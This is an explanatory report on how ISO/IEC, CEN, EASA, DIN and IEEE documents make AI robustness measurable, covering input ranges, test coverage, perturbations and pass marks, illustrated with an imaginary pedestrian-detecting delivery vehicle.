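# How standards bodies make AI robustness measurable: input ranges, scores and pass marks

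## What robustness standards are and who writes them

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance when conditions or inputs change. A speech recogniser that works well in a quiet office may fail beside a busy road, and a program that reads medical scans may change its answer if the patient lies at a slightly different angle. Standards bodies, the organisations that agree on common technical rules for industry, have begun to define a procedure for measuring robustness. A tester describes the inputs the system must handle, chooses which changes to test, computes a score, compares it with a pass mark, and repeats the measurement over time. The standards bodies' robustness documents deal mostly with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple weighted processing units. Their behaviour is hard to explain and sometimes surprises the people who built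 them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main international documents, a series numbered 24029. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), formally defines robustness as an AI system's capacity to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". A note explains that the document deals mainly with changes in the input data, and that the definition is worded broadly so as not to exclude hardware failure and other problems.

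This report uses the example of an imaginary slow delivery vehicle with a camera that detects pedestrians so that the vehicle can stop in time. Every number about the vehicle is illustrative.

Nobody could test this camera under literally "any circumstances". A digital colour image of n pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has at most 256^(3n) possible versions, according to the second part of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023). For an image of just 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 72,000 digits. Most of those images are meaningless noise, and some of the others are unusable because they show total darkness, in which an ordinary camera can't detect pedestrians. So although ISO/IEC's definition of robustness has no limits, it asks assessors to measure robustness within an input range, which is the set of inputs that the makers intend a system to handle, with bounds on attributes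 such as brightness or distance. ISO/IEC documents call this range the "domain".

The tension is clearest in the draft of the third part, where ISO/IEC (2025) repeats the phrase "any circumstances" and then divides robustness into two kinds. In-range robustness concerns unusual conditions inside the input range, while out-of-range robustness concerns inputs outside it, which the system wasn't designed for but may still meet. If the makers of the delivery vehicle planned for rain but not snow, a downpour at dusk falls under in-range robustness and a snowfall under out-of-range robustness. Under the draft, an organisation that runs a statistical assessment must document its input range and state which kind of robustness it is assessing. An outsider can check the claim that a detector "is robust" only when it comes with the range, the changes and the loss of performance that the makers are willing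 to accept.

### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

A robust system maintains certain qualities, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25059, names the qualities that an AI system can have. It organizes them in a quality model, which is a list of broad characteristics, each divided into several sub-characteristics. A buyer or assessor can compare a set of requirements with the list to find gaps.

"Functional correctness" in this model is roughly what most people call accuracy. It is the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision its users need, and it belongs to the characteristic "functional suitability". Robustness belongs to another characteristic, reliability, alongside faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. A draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2022),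 added robustness as a new entry under reliability. Its explanatory text tied robustness to maintaining functional correctness when a system meets unfamiliar, biased or invalid data, harsh surroundings, outside interference, or adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error. Its formal definition used the vaguer phrase "level of performance". The draft second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), includes "functional correctness" in the definition itself.

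Suppose the pedestrian detector finds 96 percent of pedestrians in clear daylight and 91 percent in heavy rain. The 96 percent measures its accuracy, and the gap of five percentage points measures its robustness to rain. A detector that finds only 60 percent in both conditions has no gap, so it is perfectly robust by this measure even though it misses too many pedestrians to be useful. A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with the accuracy figure. Reliability is broader than accuracy and robustness because it also includes availability, so a detector whose computer crashes every hour is unreliable however well it copes with rain.

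The 2022 draft also warns that robustness, functional correctness and efficiency can trade off. Making the detector more robust to rain may slightly reduce its performance in sunshine. Some errors are normal in machine learning, whereas testers of conventional software might hope for none, so the draft calls for careful measurement of both correctness and incorrectness.

### Who writes the documents

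The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 prepared both the 24029 robustness series and ISO/IEC 25059. JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for artificial intelligence. ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its secretariat is at ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. A working group on trustworthiness within SC 42 is responsible for the robustness series, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for the draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

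ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. They nominate experts, comment on drafts and vote. Most run a "mirror committee" that decides the national position. In Britain this is BSI's ART/1, which follows the work of SC 42 and its European counterpart and also writes national documents.

That European counterpart is JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and electrical matters respectively. The Vienna Agreement allows ISO and CEN to share work, and SC 42 prepared the second part of the robustness series with JTC 21. CEN can also adopt a finished international text, as it did in August 2024, when the 2023 edition of the quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, became a European standard with no change of wording. Under the foreword to the European edition, ISO/IEC's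 *Software engineering* (2024), the standards bodies of 34 countries had to give it national status by February 2025 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The obligation does not apply to companies. As a result of such adoptions, the same text circulates under several reference numbers, so an assessor who compares two certificates should check the year of the underlying edition before the prefix.

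SC 42 writes "horizontal" documents, meant for use across industries, so they don't specify how far away a vehicle must detect a child. Such matters belong to sector committees. ISO lists many of these among SC 42's formal partners, including the committees for road-vehicle electronics, medical equipment, machinery safety and aircraft. The list also includes outside organisations that write their own standards, such as IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, and EUROCAE, which serves civil aviation. Unlike these bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, and it publishes its guidance on AI risk free of charge. The makers of the delivery vehicle would probably need a general method from SC 42 and limits from a vehicle committee.

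### Reports, standards and drafts

A document's status determines what an assessor can do with it. A technical report collects background and existing methods but sets no requirements, so a company cannot meaningfully declare that its product conforms to one. The first part of the robustness series is a technical report. European adoption did not change its status, so the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is also a technical report.

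An International Standard can contain requirements, marked by the verb "shall", which a user must meet to claim conformity. "Should" introduces a recommendation, and "can" introduces a possibility. Under the draft third part, for example, an organisation "shall" choose a threshold before the assessment, so an organisation that has not chosen one fails to conform. Where the text uses "should" instead, an assessor can only ask why the organisation did not follow the recommendation.

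Draft standards look like published ones but don't have the same status. ISO (2024) describes the usual process. A committee draft circulates among the experts until they reach consensus. A Draft International Standard (DIS) then goes to the national bodies, and at least 75 percent of those voting must approve it. A final draft goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold. The text can change until publication, so a supplier who advertises conformity with a DIS is claiming to meet requirements that may be revised. A notice on the cover also forbids anyone to refer to the draft as an International Standard.

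Even a finished standard is normally voluntary. ISO is a non-governmental organisation and cannot make laws. Its standards gain force when a customer writes them into a contract, when a regulator or court treats them as good practice, or when a law gives them a role, as the EU AI Act does for certain European standards. Most of them also cost money, because sales help fund the system that produces them, and ISO's national members sell them. The 16-page draft of the third part costs 67 Swiss francs. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free.

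### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

| Part | Subject | Kind of document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Technical report, 31 pages | Published March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods | International Standard, 23 pages | Published August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft International Standard, 16 pages | Voting closed April 2026 |

In Part 1, ISO/IEC surveys the field and sorts assessment methods by the kind of evidence they yield. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets, and another laboratory with the same data can reproduce the result. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement. Their results are harder to reproduce, but they cover conditions that a prepared dataset may lack.

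For the delivery vehicle, a statistical test could show how many more pedestrians the detector misses in rain. A formal proof could show that brightening a particular image, up to a fixed limit, never makes the detector miss the person in it. Drivers who follow the vehicle around a town for a month could report whether it behaves sensibly. ISO/IEC states in Part 1 that in current practice each method yields only partial indicators, and an evaluator has to combine several of them.

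Part 2 covers proof and introduces four properties that an assessor can require of a network: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Part 3 covers testing with data, from a system's first specification to its retirement.

The standard for statistical methods is the last to arrive, although according to Part 1 they are the most common approach. SC 42 agreed in October 2019 to put the project on formal methods to a ballot and published the standard in August 2023. It took the same first step for statistical methods only in April 2023. The draft sent to the national bodies is dated 8 December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, and the ISO/IEC catalogue shows no later stage than 40.60, the code for the close of voting. The second edition of the quality model is at the same stage after a vote that ended on 12 March 2026, and the 2023 edition remains in force until the new one appears.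 So a team that tests its network by running it on altered data and counting errors must choose between a published report without requirements and a draft whose requirements may still change. Only a team that proves properties mathematically has a finished international standard to follow. None of the three parts is devoted to empirical methods.

### The six-step workflow

Part 1 also contains a workflow of six steps, which applies whatever the method.

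The assessor first sets goals by deciding which properties of the system matter and which metrics will show whether the system has them. These become decision criteria that stakeholders can approve. For the pedestrian detector, a goal might be that heavy rain shall not lower the share of pedestrians found by more than three percentage points. Unlike "the detector shall cope with bad weather", this goal specifies a change, a quantity and a limit.

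Planning comes next, and ISO/IEC describes it at greater length than any other step. The assessor chooses the methods, the test environment, the data to collect, the ranges the data must cover and the edge cases to include. These choices go into a testing protocol, which sets out the reasons for the tests, their design, the planned analysis and how records will be kept. ISO/IEC refers readers to the plan for a clinical investigation of a medical device as a model for the protocol's contents. In both fields, writing the plan in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. For the detector, the protocol would specify how heavy "heavy rain" is, how many pedestrians must appear and at what distances, and whether the rain is real or simulated.

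The third step is to run the test in the real world, in simulation or in both. In the fourth step, the assessor analyses the results using the metrics from the first step. For example, if the detector found 96 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 91 percent in rain, its detection rate fell by five percentage points.

Interpretation, the fifth step, is easy to confuse with analysis but requires different skills. The five-point difference is an average, so somebody has to check whether the pedestrians the detector lost were distant figures or children close to the car. They also have to check whether the test contained enough rainy scenes for a five-point difference to be meaningful.

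The last step is the decision. Five points exceed the limit of three, so the detector fails. The assessor then returns to whichever earlier step was deficient, perhaps to re-plan the tests, add goals or change the metrics. This is sensible when the first round has exposed a flaw in the test, such as unrealistic simulated rain. But a team that dislikes its result could also pass without improving anything, by returning to the first step and raising the limit from three points to six. Part 1, as a report, has no rule to prevent that. The draft of Part 3 goes somewhat further by requiring the organisation to set the threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. An assessor who receives only the final result should therefore also ask for the protocol, with its date and every later version.

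## Describing the range of inputs a system must handle

Before anyone can test the delivery vehicle's camera, its makers must write down the conditions in which they expect it to find pedestrians. They describe these conditions using attributes, which are properties of the input or its surroundings that people or instruments can measure or categorise, such as brightness or road type. According to ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, choosing attributes is often not straightforward, because some input ranges are much harder to describe than others.

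### The rules in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The basic rules are in Part 2, the standard on formal methods, but they matter just as much for testing, and the draft of Part 3 refers back to them. ISO/IEC requires a clearly defined set of attributes that determines the input range. It recommends that the description be detailed enough for the system to do its task, and that the training data be representative of the inputs the system will receive in use. Only the first of these uses the word "shall", so a company could define its attributes clearly, train its network on pictures from a country whose streets are quite different from those where the system will be used, and still claim conformity.

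Limits on each attribute are also recommended, not required. The mandatory rule uses the term "bounded objects", but ISO/IEC defines a bounded object as one that a finite number of attributes can represent, so a list of five attributes without any limits would satisfy the wording. A tester still needs limits to know which inputs to collect. Limits are useful even when the possible inputs are infinite, as English sentences are, because the makers of a text system can set a maximum sentence length.

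Attributes also help testers make new inputs from existing ones. If brightness is an attribute with a lower limit, a tester can darken a photograph to that limit and know that the result is still within the input range. This works only if the attribute is meaningful, so single pixel values make poor attributes for camera images.

ISO/IEC illustrates the idea with a system that captures faces. The face should measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70 percent of it to be visible. The system can also detect half-profile faces if most of the features are visible, but less accurately. It works best with the camera at face height, and performance declines once the view moves more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

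A photograph of a face 60 pixels wide and high, 80 percent visible and seen from 10 degrees above, is clearly inside this range. A face of 35 by 35 pixels is outside, and so is one with a scarf over 40 percent of it. It is unclear whether the range includes a shop ceiling camera that looks down at 45 degrees, because the example describes where performance declines but gives no angle at which the range ends. It also gives no number for "most of the facial features". Anyone turning this example into a real specification would have to decide whether the ceiling camera is outside the range or inside it with a lower expected accuracy, in which case every missed face would count against the system.

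The minimum of 40 pixels also describes the image and not the place where somebody will install the camera. An installer needs a distance. For a simple camera, a person's height in the image is roughly

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 43 pixels high at 40 metres, while a child of 1.1 metres is only about 28. A range that specifies only distance covers both, although the child is much harder to detect. The makers of the delivery vehicle should either add the pedestrian's height as an attribute or test with children at every distance.

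### How road standards list operating conditions

Makers who list a vehicle's operating conditions from scratch are likely to forget some, so ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a checklist. It contains requirements for describing an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as weather, light and road type, in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. The standard is mainly for levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while a level 4 vehicle can manage alone within its operating conditions.

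ISO sorts these conditions into three groups:

- Scenery elements have a fixed place. They include roads, junctions, signs and traffic lights. A drawbridge counts as scenery because its location stays the same when it opens.
- Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements move. They include other road users and the vehicle itself, so its own speed belongs here.

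Each group branches into finer attributes, and makers may add their own if they explain where these belong and how to measure them. Under an ISO rule that discourages vague descriptions, a maker who names a general attribute includes everything beneath it, so writing only "rainfall" includes cloudbursts. If the vehicle copes only with light rain, below 2.5 millimetres per hour, the description should include that limit. Likewise, a maker who names a zone, such as a port or a town centre, includes everything inside it except what is explicitly excluded.

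The description of what a vehicle can do is separate from the description of the place where it will work, which ISO calls the target operational domain. A town may have snow every January even if the vehicle wasn't designed for it. Where the place has conditions outside the vehicle's range, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk. The operator might, for instance, suspend deliveries when it snows. ISO accepts that no description will in practice cover everything that can happen in a real place, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for a vehicle that crosses it.

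ISO still lists the first edition of ISO 34503, from August 2023, in its catalogue. The British document on the same subject, PAS 1883, has changed more. BSI published it in 2020 as a separate classification, which fed into the international standard. BSI (2025) has since removed the content that ISO 34503 replaced, so a supplier who still cites the 2020 edition is using a withdrawn classification. PAS 1883 is now a free guide to applying ISO 34503, with more examples and more detail on the grammar of descriptions. According to BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), the guide also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

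### A range table for the delivery vehicle

Suppose the makers of the delivery vehicle go through ISO's list, fix the scenery as the paved streets of one town, and keep five attributes that affect how well the camera finds pedestrians. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Attribute | How a tester measures it | Limits | Four bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light meter near the pedestrian | 1,000 to 100,000 lux | 1,000–3,200; 3,200–10,000; 10,000–32,000; 32,000–100,000 |
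| Rain | Rain gauge | 0 to 10 mm per hour | 0–2.5; 2.5–5; 5–7.5; 7.5–10 |
| Distance to the pedestrian | Laser rangefinder | 5 to 40 m | 5–10; 10–20; 20–30; 30–40 |
| Share of the body hidden | Outline drawn by hand on the image | 0 to 30% | 0–7.5; 7.5–15; 15–22.5; 22.5–30 |
| Speed of the vehicle | Wheel sensors | 0 to 30 km/h | 0–7.5; 7.5–15; 15–22.5; 22.5–30 |

The lower light limit is a gloomy day and the upper limit is direct sunshine, so the range excludes night. Each light band's upper limit is about 3.2 times its lower limit. Four equal bands of about 25,000 lux would have put a dark, wet afternoon in the same band as a bright but cloudy noon.

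The distances follow from the task. At 30 km/h the vehicle covers 8.3 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs

8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 16 metres

to stop. A range that ended at 15 metres would be clearly defined and easy to test, but the vehicle could pass every test and still be unable to stop in time. ISO/IEC's recommendation that the description be sufficient for the task is meant to prevent this. With a limit of 40 metres, the camera has almost three seconds at full speed in which to find the person before the vehicle must start to react.

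Testers can use a recorded image to measure how much of a person's body was hidden, but on the road no instrument can measure this for an undetected person behind a parked van. That makes it a difficult attribute to use, because ISO requires makers to define operating conditions so that the vehicle can detect whether it is still within them. Light, rain and speed meet this requirement far more easily. Detecting out-of-range inputs during use is a separate task.

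### The whole function and its machine-learning part

Most of this table describes the street, but a neural network receives only images. To deal with this difference in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes two descriptions in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. One covers the operating conditions of the whole system, such as the weather in which an aircraft may land. The other covers the machine-learning part, meaning the trained model and the ordinary software and hardware that prepare its input and process its output. EASA argues that the description of the whole system lacks the detail engineers need to select and prepare training data.

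EASA and ISO 34503 use the term "operational design domain" differently. EASA reserves it for the machine-learning part of a system and calls the conditions of the whole system its "operational domain". In ISO 34503, the operational design domain belongs to the whole driving system. An assessor who compares documents from an aircraft supplier and a car supplier has to check which level the term refers to in each.

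Under EASA's approach, a developer defines the attributes of the machine-learning part and traces each one back to an attribute of the whole system, if there is one. EASA mentions camera brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration as attributes that have no counterpart. The delivery vehicle's makers might keep "rain up to 10 mm per hour" for the vehicle and add "blur of up to three pixels" for the network, since rough paving can shake the camera in any weather.

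The limits at the two levels can also differ. The machine-learning part usually has the same range as the whole system or a narrower one. For instance, if a laser scanner took over from the camera below 1,000 lux, the delivery vehicle could work at night, and its light range would extend lower than the camera's. In exceptional cases, EASA also allows the machine-learning part to have a wider range than the system, where this improves the model. The makers might train the network on pedestrians up to 60 metres away so that it performs better at 40.

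It is less clear how to get from the first description to the second. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) point out that developers have no further guidance on these concepts, and propose a framework in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues had already tried to characterise the conditions through the data that a system receives, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). They contrasted this with the scenario-based approach that engineers use for self-driving cars.

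EASA's concept paper is guidance, but binding detail may follow. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comments for three months. EASA presents the specifications as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements. The described range of inputs remains central to the agency's approach. In a paper for a 2026 meeting under the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

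### Starting from intended use or from field data

The makers can find attributes and limits in two ways, and ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 allows for both. In a top-down description, they start with the intended use and divide it into smaller pieces. For a self-driving vehicle, they divide the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, then divide each of these again. In a bottom-up description, engineers collect the system's failures from field data, look for what they have in common, and add to the description any kind of change that nobody had thought of.

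ISO/IEC recommends starting a project with the top-down approach and formally describing the expected difficulties, how much they vary and how intense they are. Bottom-up corrections come during development, when the team knows more. This order makes sense because a new system has no field data. Experts can also include conditions that have not yet occurred, such as a street festival that fills the road with people in costume, but they can only list what they think of. Recordings can include conditions the experts missed, but only those that occurred where and when the recordings were made.

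Bottom-up corrections carry a risk. Suppose a test shows that the detector often fails in rain above 7 mm per hour. The team can improve the detector or lower the limit from 10 mm to 7 mm per hour. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research and rules, accept both responses when observations contradict a system's assumptions. They recommend continuous monitoring in safety-critical systems to detect assumptions that no longer hold. If the makers of the delivery vehicle lower the rain limit, they should also keep the vehicle off the road in heavier rain, where the detector often fails.

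Ullrich and colleagues also observe that a system's test data contains assumptions about where the system may operate, even if nobody has written them down. An assessor can therefore check the stated range against the test data. If the table allows 10 mm of rain per hour but the wettest test image shows 6 mm, the makers have evidence only up to 6 mm.

### Linked attributes and gaps

A table that sets limits for each variable separately includes every combination of values within those limits. Real conditions are rarely spread evenly across these combinations, and some combinations of extreme values may be dangerous or impossible.

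Often the limit of one attribute should depend on another. In an example from ISO 34503, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. ISO requires makers to define such relationships in a set format. The relationships may also include time, such as allowing heavy rain for no more than two minutes. EASA similarly provides for correlated ranges. The makers of the delivery vehicle could add a rule that it slows to 15 km/h when rain exceeds 5 mm per hour.

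Rare combinations of conditions need more care than forbidden ones. The makers can exclude fast driving in heavy rain because they control the vehicle's speed, but they can't control the weather. The range should include bright sunshine during heavy rain, even though it is unusual, because the vehicle will eventually meet it and sunshine on a wet road causes glare.

Can a computer find these relationships in recorded data? Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a method that does so. Every recorded situation becomes a point whose coordinates are its attribute values. The method then works as follows:

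1. The program sets some records aside for later and removes near-duplicates from the rest.
2. It places a bell-shaped function on each remaining point. The function equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Points with close neighbours get wide bells that bridge the space between them, while isolated points get narrow ones. The greatest width is the typical gap between neighbours multiplied by √(ln N), where N is the number of points.
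3. The program combines the bells into one score between 0 and 1 for any new situation x:

   α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two points each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the engineers have examples of situations that are definitely outside the range, the program then shrinks the most influential bells until each example scores below a set maximum. Finally, the program uses the records from the first step to choose the score at which the range begins. The engineers decide in advance what share of genuine situations they are willing to exclude by mistake, for example 10 percent.

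The researchers compared the new method's result with a convex hull, the shape a stretched rubber band would form around the points. A convex hull has no dents or holes, so it includes any gap in the data. They scored each shape by dividing the area it shares with the true shape by the area covered by at least one of them. For a range made of two separate blobs, the new method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488. For a banana-shaped range, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. For a ring, the scores were almost equal, at 0.892 and 0.898, but the hull wrongly included the hole in the middle, whereas the new method mostly added a thin border.

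They then tried the method on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The vertical component had 622,110 data points and the horizontal one had 385,925. The correct ranges were known, so the researchers could check the results. More than 99 percent of the situations that the method accepted were inside the range. Accepting every test situation would have been right 79 percent of the time in the vertical case and 74 percent in the horizontal one.

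The method was much worse at finding the whole range. With the 10 percent setting, it recognised 59 percent of valid vertical situations and 46 percent of valid horizontal ones. These results are consistent with the setting, which applies to new situations that resemble the recorded ones. Large parts of the correct range never appeared in the data, so the program had no basis for including them.

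The new method handled gaps more successfully. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical component's range, the convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of test points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent once the program had examples from that region.

Christensen and colleagues offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge, and their results support that modest role. Because a range derived from data reflects where a system has operated, it includes dangerous situations in the recordings unless somebody marks them, and it leaves out safe ones that nobody recorded. The number of attributes also matters. In an artificial test with five attributes and sparse data, the overlap at a fixed cut-off never exceeded 0.029 with the standard rule for the width of the bells, although another setting reached 0.591. The delivery vehicle also has five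 attributes. Its makers would do better to start with their table and use recordings to look for missing links and gaps.

### Covering the combinations

Each of the five attributes in the table has four bands, so the number of possible combinations, or test cells, is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁵ = 1,024.

With 100 pedestrians in every cell, the makers would need 102,400 examples. Adding the pedestrian's height as a sixth attribute with four bands would raise the number of cells to 4,096. The speed rule removes the two highest speed bands wherever one of the two highest rain bands applies, which eliminates 2 × 2 × 4³ = 256 of the original 1,024 cells and leaves 768.

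The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 requires testers to cover the range as much as possible, with complete and representative data, though they don't have to fill every cell. They must compare each part of the range with its own pass mark. They must also examine each perturbation separately wherever possible, then test "meaningful combinations" of them. The draft does not define "meaningful", so the makers have to defend their choice. They must also justify any division of the range into regions, because a convenient division could hide a weakness. ISO 34503 similarly requires the set of test scenarios to be compared with the described conditions and the coverage to be analysed.

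Software testers have a well-known shortcut for such problems called pairwise testing, which covers every combination of two bands. The table's five attributes form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of bands, such as the darkest light with the heaviest rain, which makes 160 in total. Each test cell contains ten of these combinations, so 16 well-chosen cells can cover them all. (Before testing, the makers would have to replace any cells that break the speed rule.) But the same 16 cells cover only a quarter of the 640 combinations of three bands. If the detector fails only when a partly hidden pedestrian stands in dim light and rain, pairwise testing will probably miss the failure. The makers could use it for the range as a whole and test far more densely where they expect trouble.

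Coverage also depends on how often each condition occurs. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser built for a population that is half male and half female. If 80 percent of the actual speakers are men, its overall performance may change even though every voice is of a kind it was built for. The same can happen with the detector in the running example, which finds 96 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and 91 percent in heavy rain. It would find 95.5 percent overall in a town where 10 percent of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, and 94 percent in a town where 40 percent do. Both towns fit the same table of limits, so the makers should record the expected frequencies beside the limits.

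### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

A narrow range can make a weak detector look strong. Suppose the camera finds 97 percent of pedestrians in each of the three brighter light bands and 80 percent in the darkest one. With equal numbers of pedestrians in each band, the average is just under 93 percent. If the makers raise the lower limit from 1,000 to 3,200 lux, they remove the darkest band and the average becomes 97 percent, although the camera is the same. The change is honest if the vehicle is never driven in light below the new limit. But a buyer who sees only the two percentages will think the detector has improved. For the same reason, nobody can fairly compare two suppliers' scores if their ranges differ.

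A wide range can mislead just as badly. To impress a buyer, the makers might raise the rain limit from 10 to 50 mm per hour and keep almost the same test data. If only 20 of 10,000 test pedestrians appear in rain above 10 mm per hour, the detector could miss all 20 and lose only 0.2 percentage points overall. The table would then list heavy rain as safe, even though the detector could pass the test without detecting anyone in it. Separate results for each rainfall band would expose the failure, if each band has enough examples.

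Too wide a range can also penalise a good detector. If the makers extended the distance from 40 to 100 metres, the camera would miss many of the farthest pedestrians, because even an adult 100 metres away would be only about 17 pixels tall. It might then fail its test for missing people who are still six stopping distances away.

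## Choosing the changes to test and the behaviour to require

A table of limits lists the inputs the delivery vehicle's camera has to handle, but it doesn't define what counts as handling them. If rain blurs the picture of a pedestrian, the makers could require the detector to find the person anyway, to keep its estimate of the distance within half a metre, or to warn that the image is too blurred. Each requirement needs a different test, so *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines robustness as maintaining "specified acceptable behaviour", whereas the ISO/IEC definition refers to a level of performance.

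The makers also have to name the changes, which the standards call perturbations. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the EU AI Act, criticises instructions such as "robust to dissimilar inputs", because a model may work on new data from its own field and fail entirely on data from another. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC makes naming the perturbations the first step of an assessment. An assessor who wants a mathematical proof must also state the expected response in advance. For a statistical test, the assessor can leave it implicit if the test data already capture it, for example because a person has marked every pedestrian in the rainy pictures.

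### Where the changes come from

DIN SPEC 92001-2, a specification on robustness (DIN, 2020), sorts perturbations by their origin. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attacks, and corruption robustness concerns unintended changes, such as noise, ageing hardware or a shift in the kind of incoming data. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that corruption robustness also includes "spatial robustness", the ability to handle images that have moved or turned.

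The specification sets separate requirements for the two families but the same stages for both: a threat analysis, an analysis of likelihood and impact, an evaluation and countermeasures. The separate requirements make sense because the makers of the delivery vehicle can estimate from weather records how often heavy rain falls, but have no such record for an attacker who looks for the detector's weakest point. Likelihood and impact also help the makers decide what to test first. Raindrops on the lens are common and could hide a child, so they come before upside-down pictures, which would also cause detection errors but would occur only if a mechanic mounted the camera the wrong way up.

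IEEE uses the same division. IEEE 3129, a set of test specifications and indicators for image recognition services (IEEE, 2023), covers "common corruption" and adversarial attacks. A companion standard for language-processing services, IEEE 3168, also provides a method for categorising perturbations. IEEE (2024) gives the random deletion, addition or repetition of characters or words as examples of general corruptions in text.

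### Severity levels and combinations

A test of robustness to rain must specify how much rain. Many researchers use numbered severity levels, following *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which scored image classifiers at five levels of each corruption.

Severity levels rank the tests of a single perturbation, but two perturbations at the same level aren't necessarily equally hard. *AegisBench* (2026) tests whether detectors find people in aerial search-and-rescue images. At the highest of its three levels, smoke haze and dust haze leave almost the same contrast in the image (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet one detector found 39 percent of the people in one haze and only 6 percent in the other. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) calibrated its levels more carefully, using two measures of image similarity on 500 pictures from each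 dataset, but its simulated sensor faults at level five were still often harsher than its natural corruptions.

The levels in *AegisBench* don't correspond to any measured real event either, so a buyer who reads that a detector "passes level 3" learns little about how it will perform in real rain. The makers of the delivery vehicle would do better to take their levels from the range table: 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 millimetres of rain per hour.

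The draft of Part 3 requires perturbations to be tested both separately and in combination, with good reason. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy rain lowers the detector's score by five percentage points and dim light lowers it by two. The two losses add up to seven points, but a dark downpour could lower the score by 15, because drops on the lens scatter the little light there is. Only a combined test would reveal this larger loss, but the team would still need separate tests to tell whether to work on handling rain or darkness.

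Comparisons between perturbations are easiest to trust when the tester applies each one to the same pictures. In ISO/IEC's example, a tester splits a noise test by type of noise, which doesn't distort the result because each part uses the same underlying images. If a tester instead compared rainy pictures of a school street with dim pictures of an industrial estate, the results would partly reflect the difference between the two places.

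### Inside and outside the input range

The draft of Part 3 explains in-range and out-of-range robustness using the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background conversation, a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file are difficult conditions within its range. Rare words and technical terms borrowed from English are also within range because they are part of the language, though unusual.

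Austrian German lies outside the range, since its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. ISO/IEC stresses that testing the system on Austrian speakers doesn't mean it is designed for them. The test shows users what would happen if they used the system in Vienna anyway. The assessor has to choose how far outside the range to go: Austrian German alone, Austrian and Swiss German, or every other form of German, including those of Belgium, Luxembourg and Liechtenstein. A claim of "out-of-range robustness" is of little use unless the supplier states which of these it tested.

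The line between in-range and out-of-range robustness is less clear when only the mix of familiar inputs changes, as when a recogniser receives more male voices than its makers expected. The draft gives this as an example of out-of-range robustness, but also discusses shifts in data distribution under in-range robustness. Until ISO/IEC settles the matter, an assessor should record such a shift separately.

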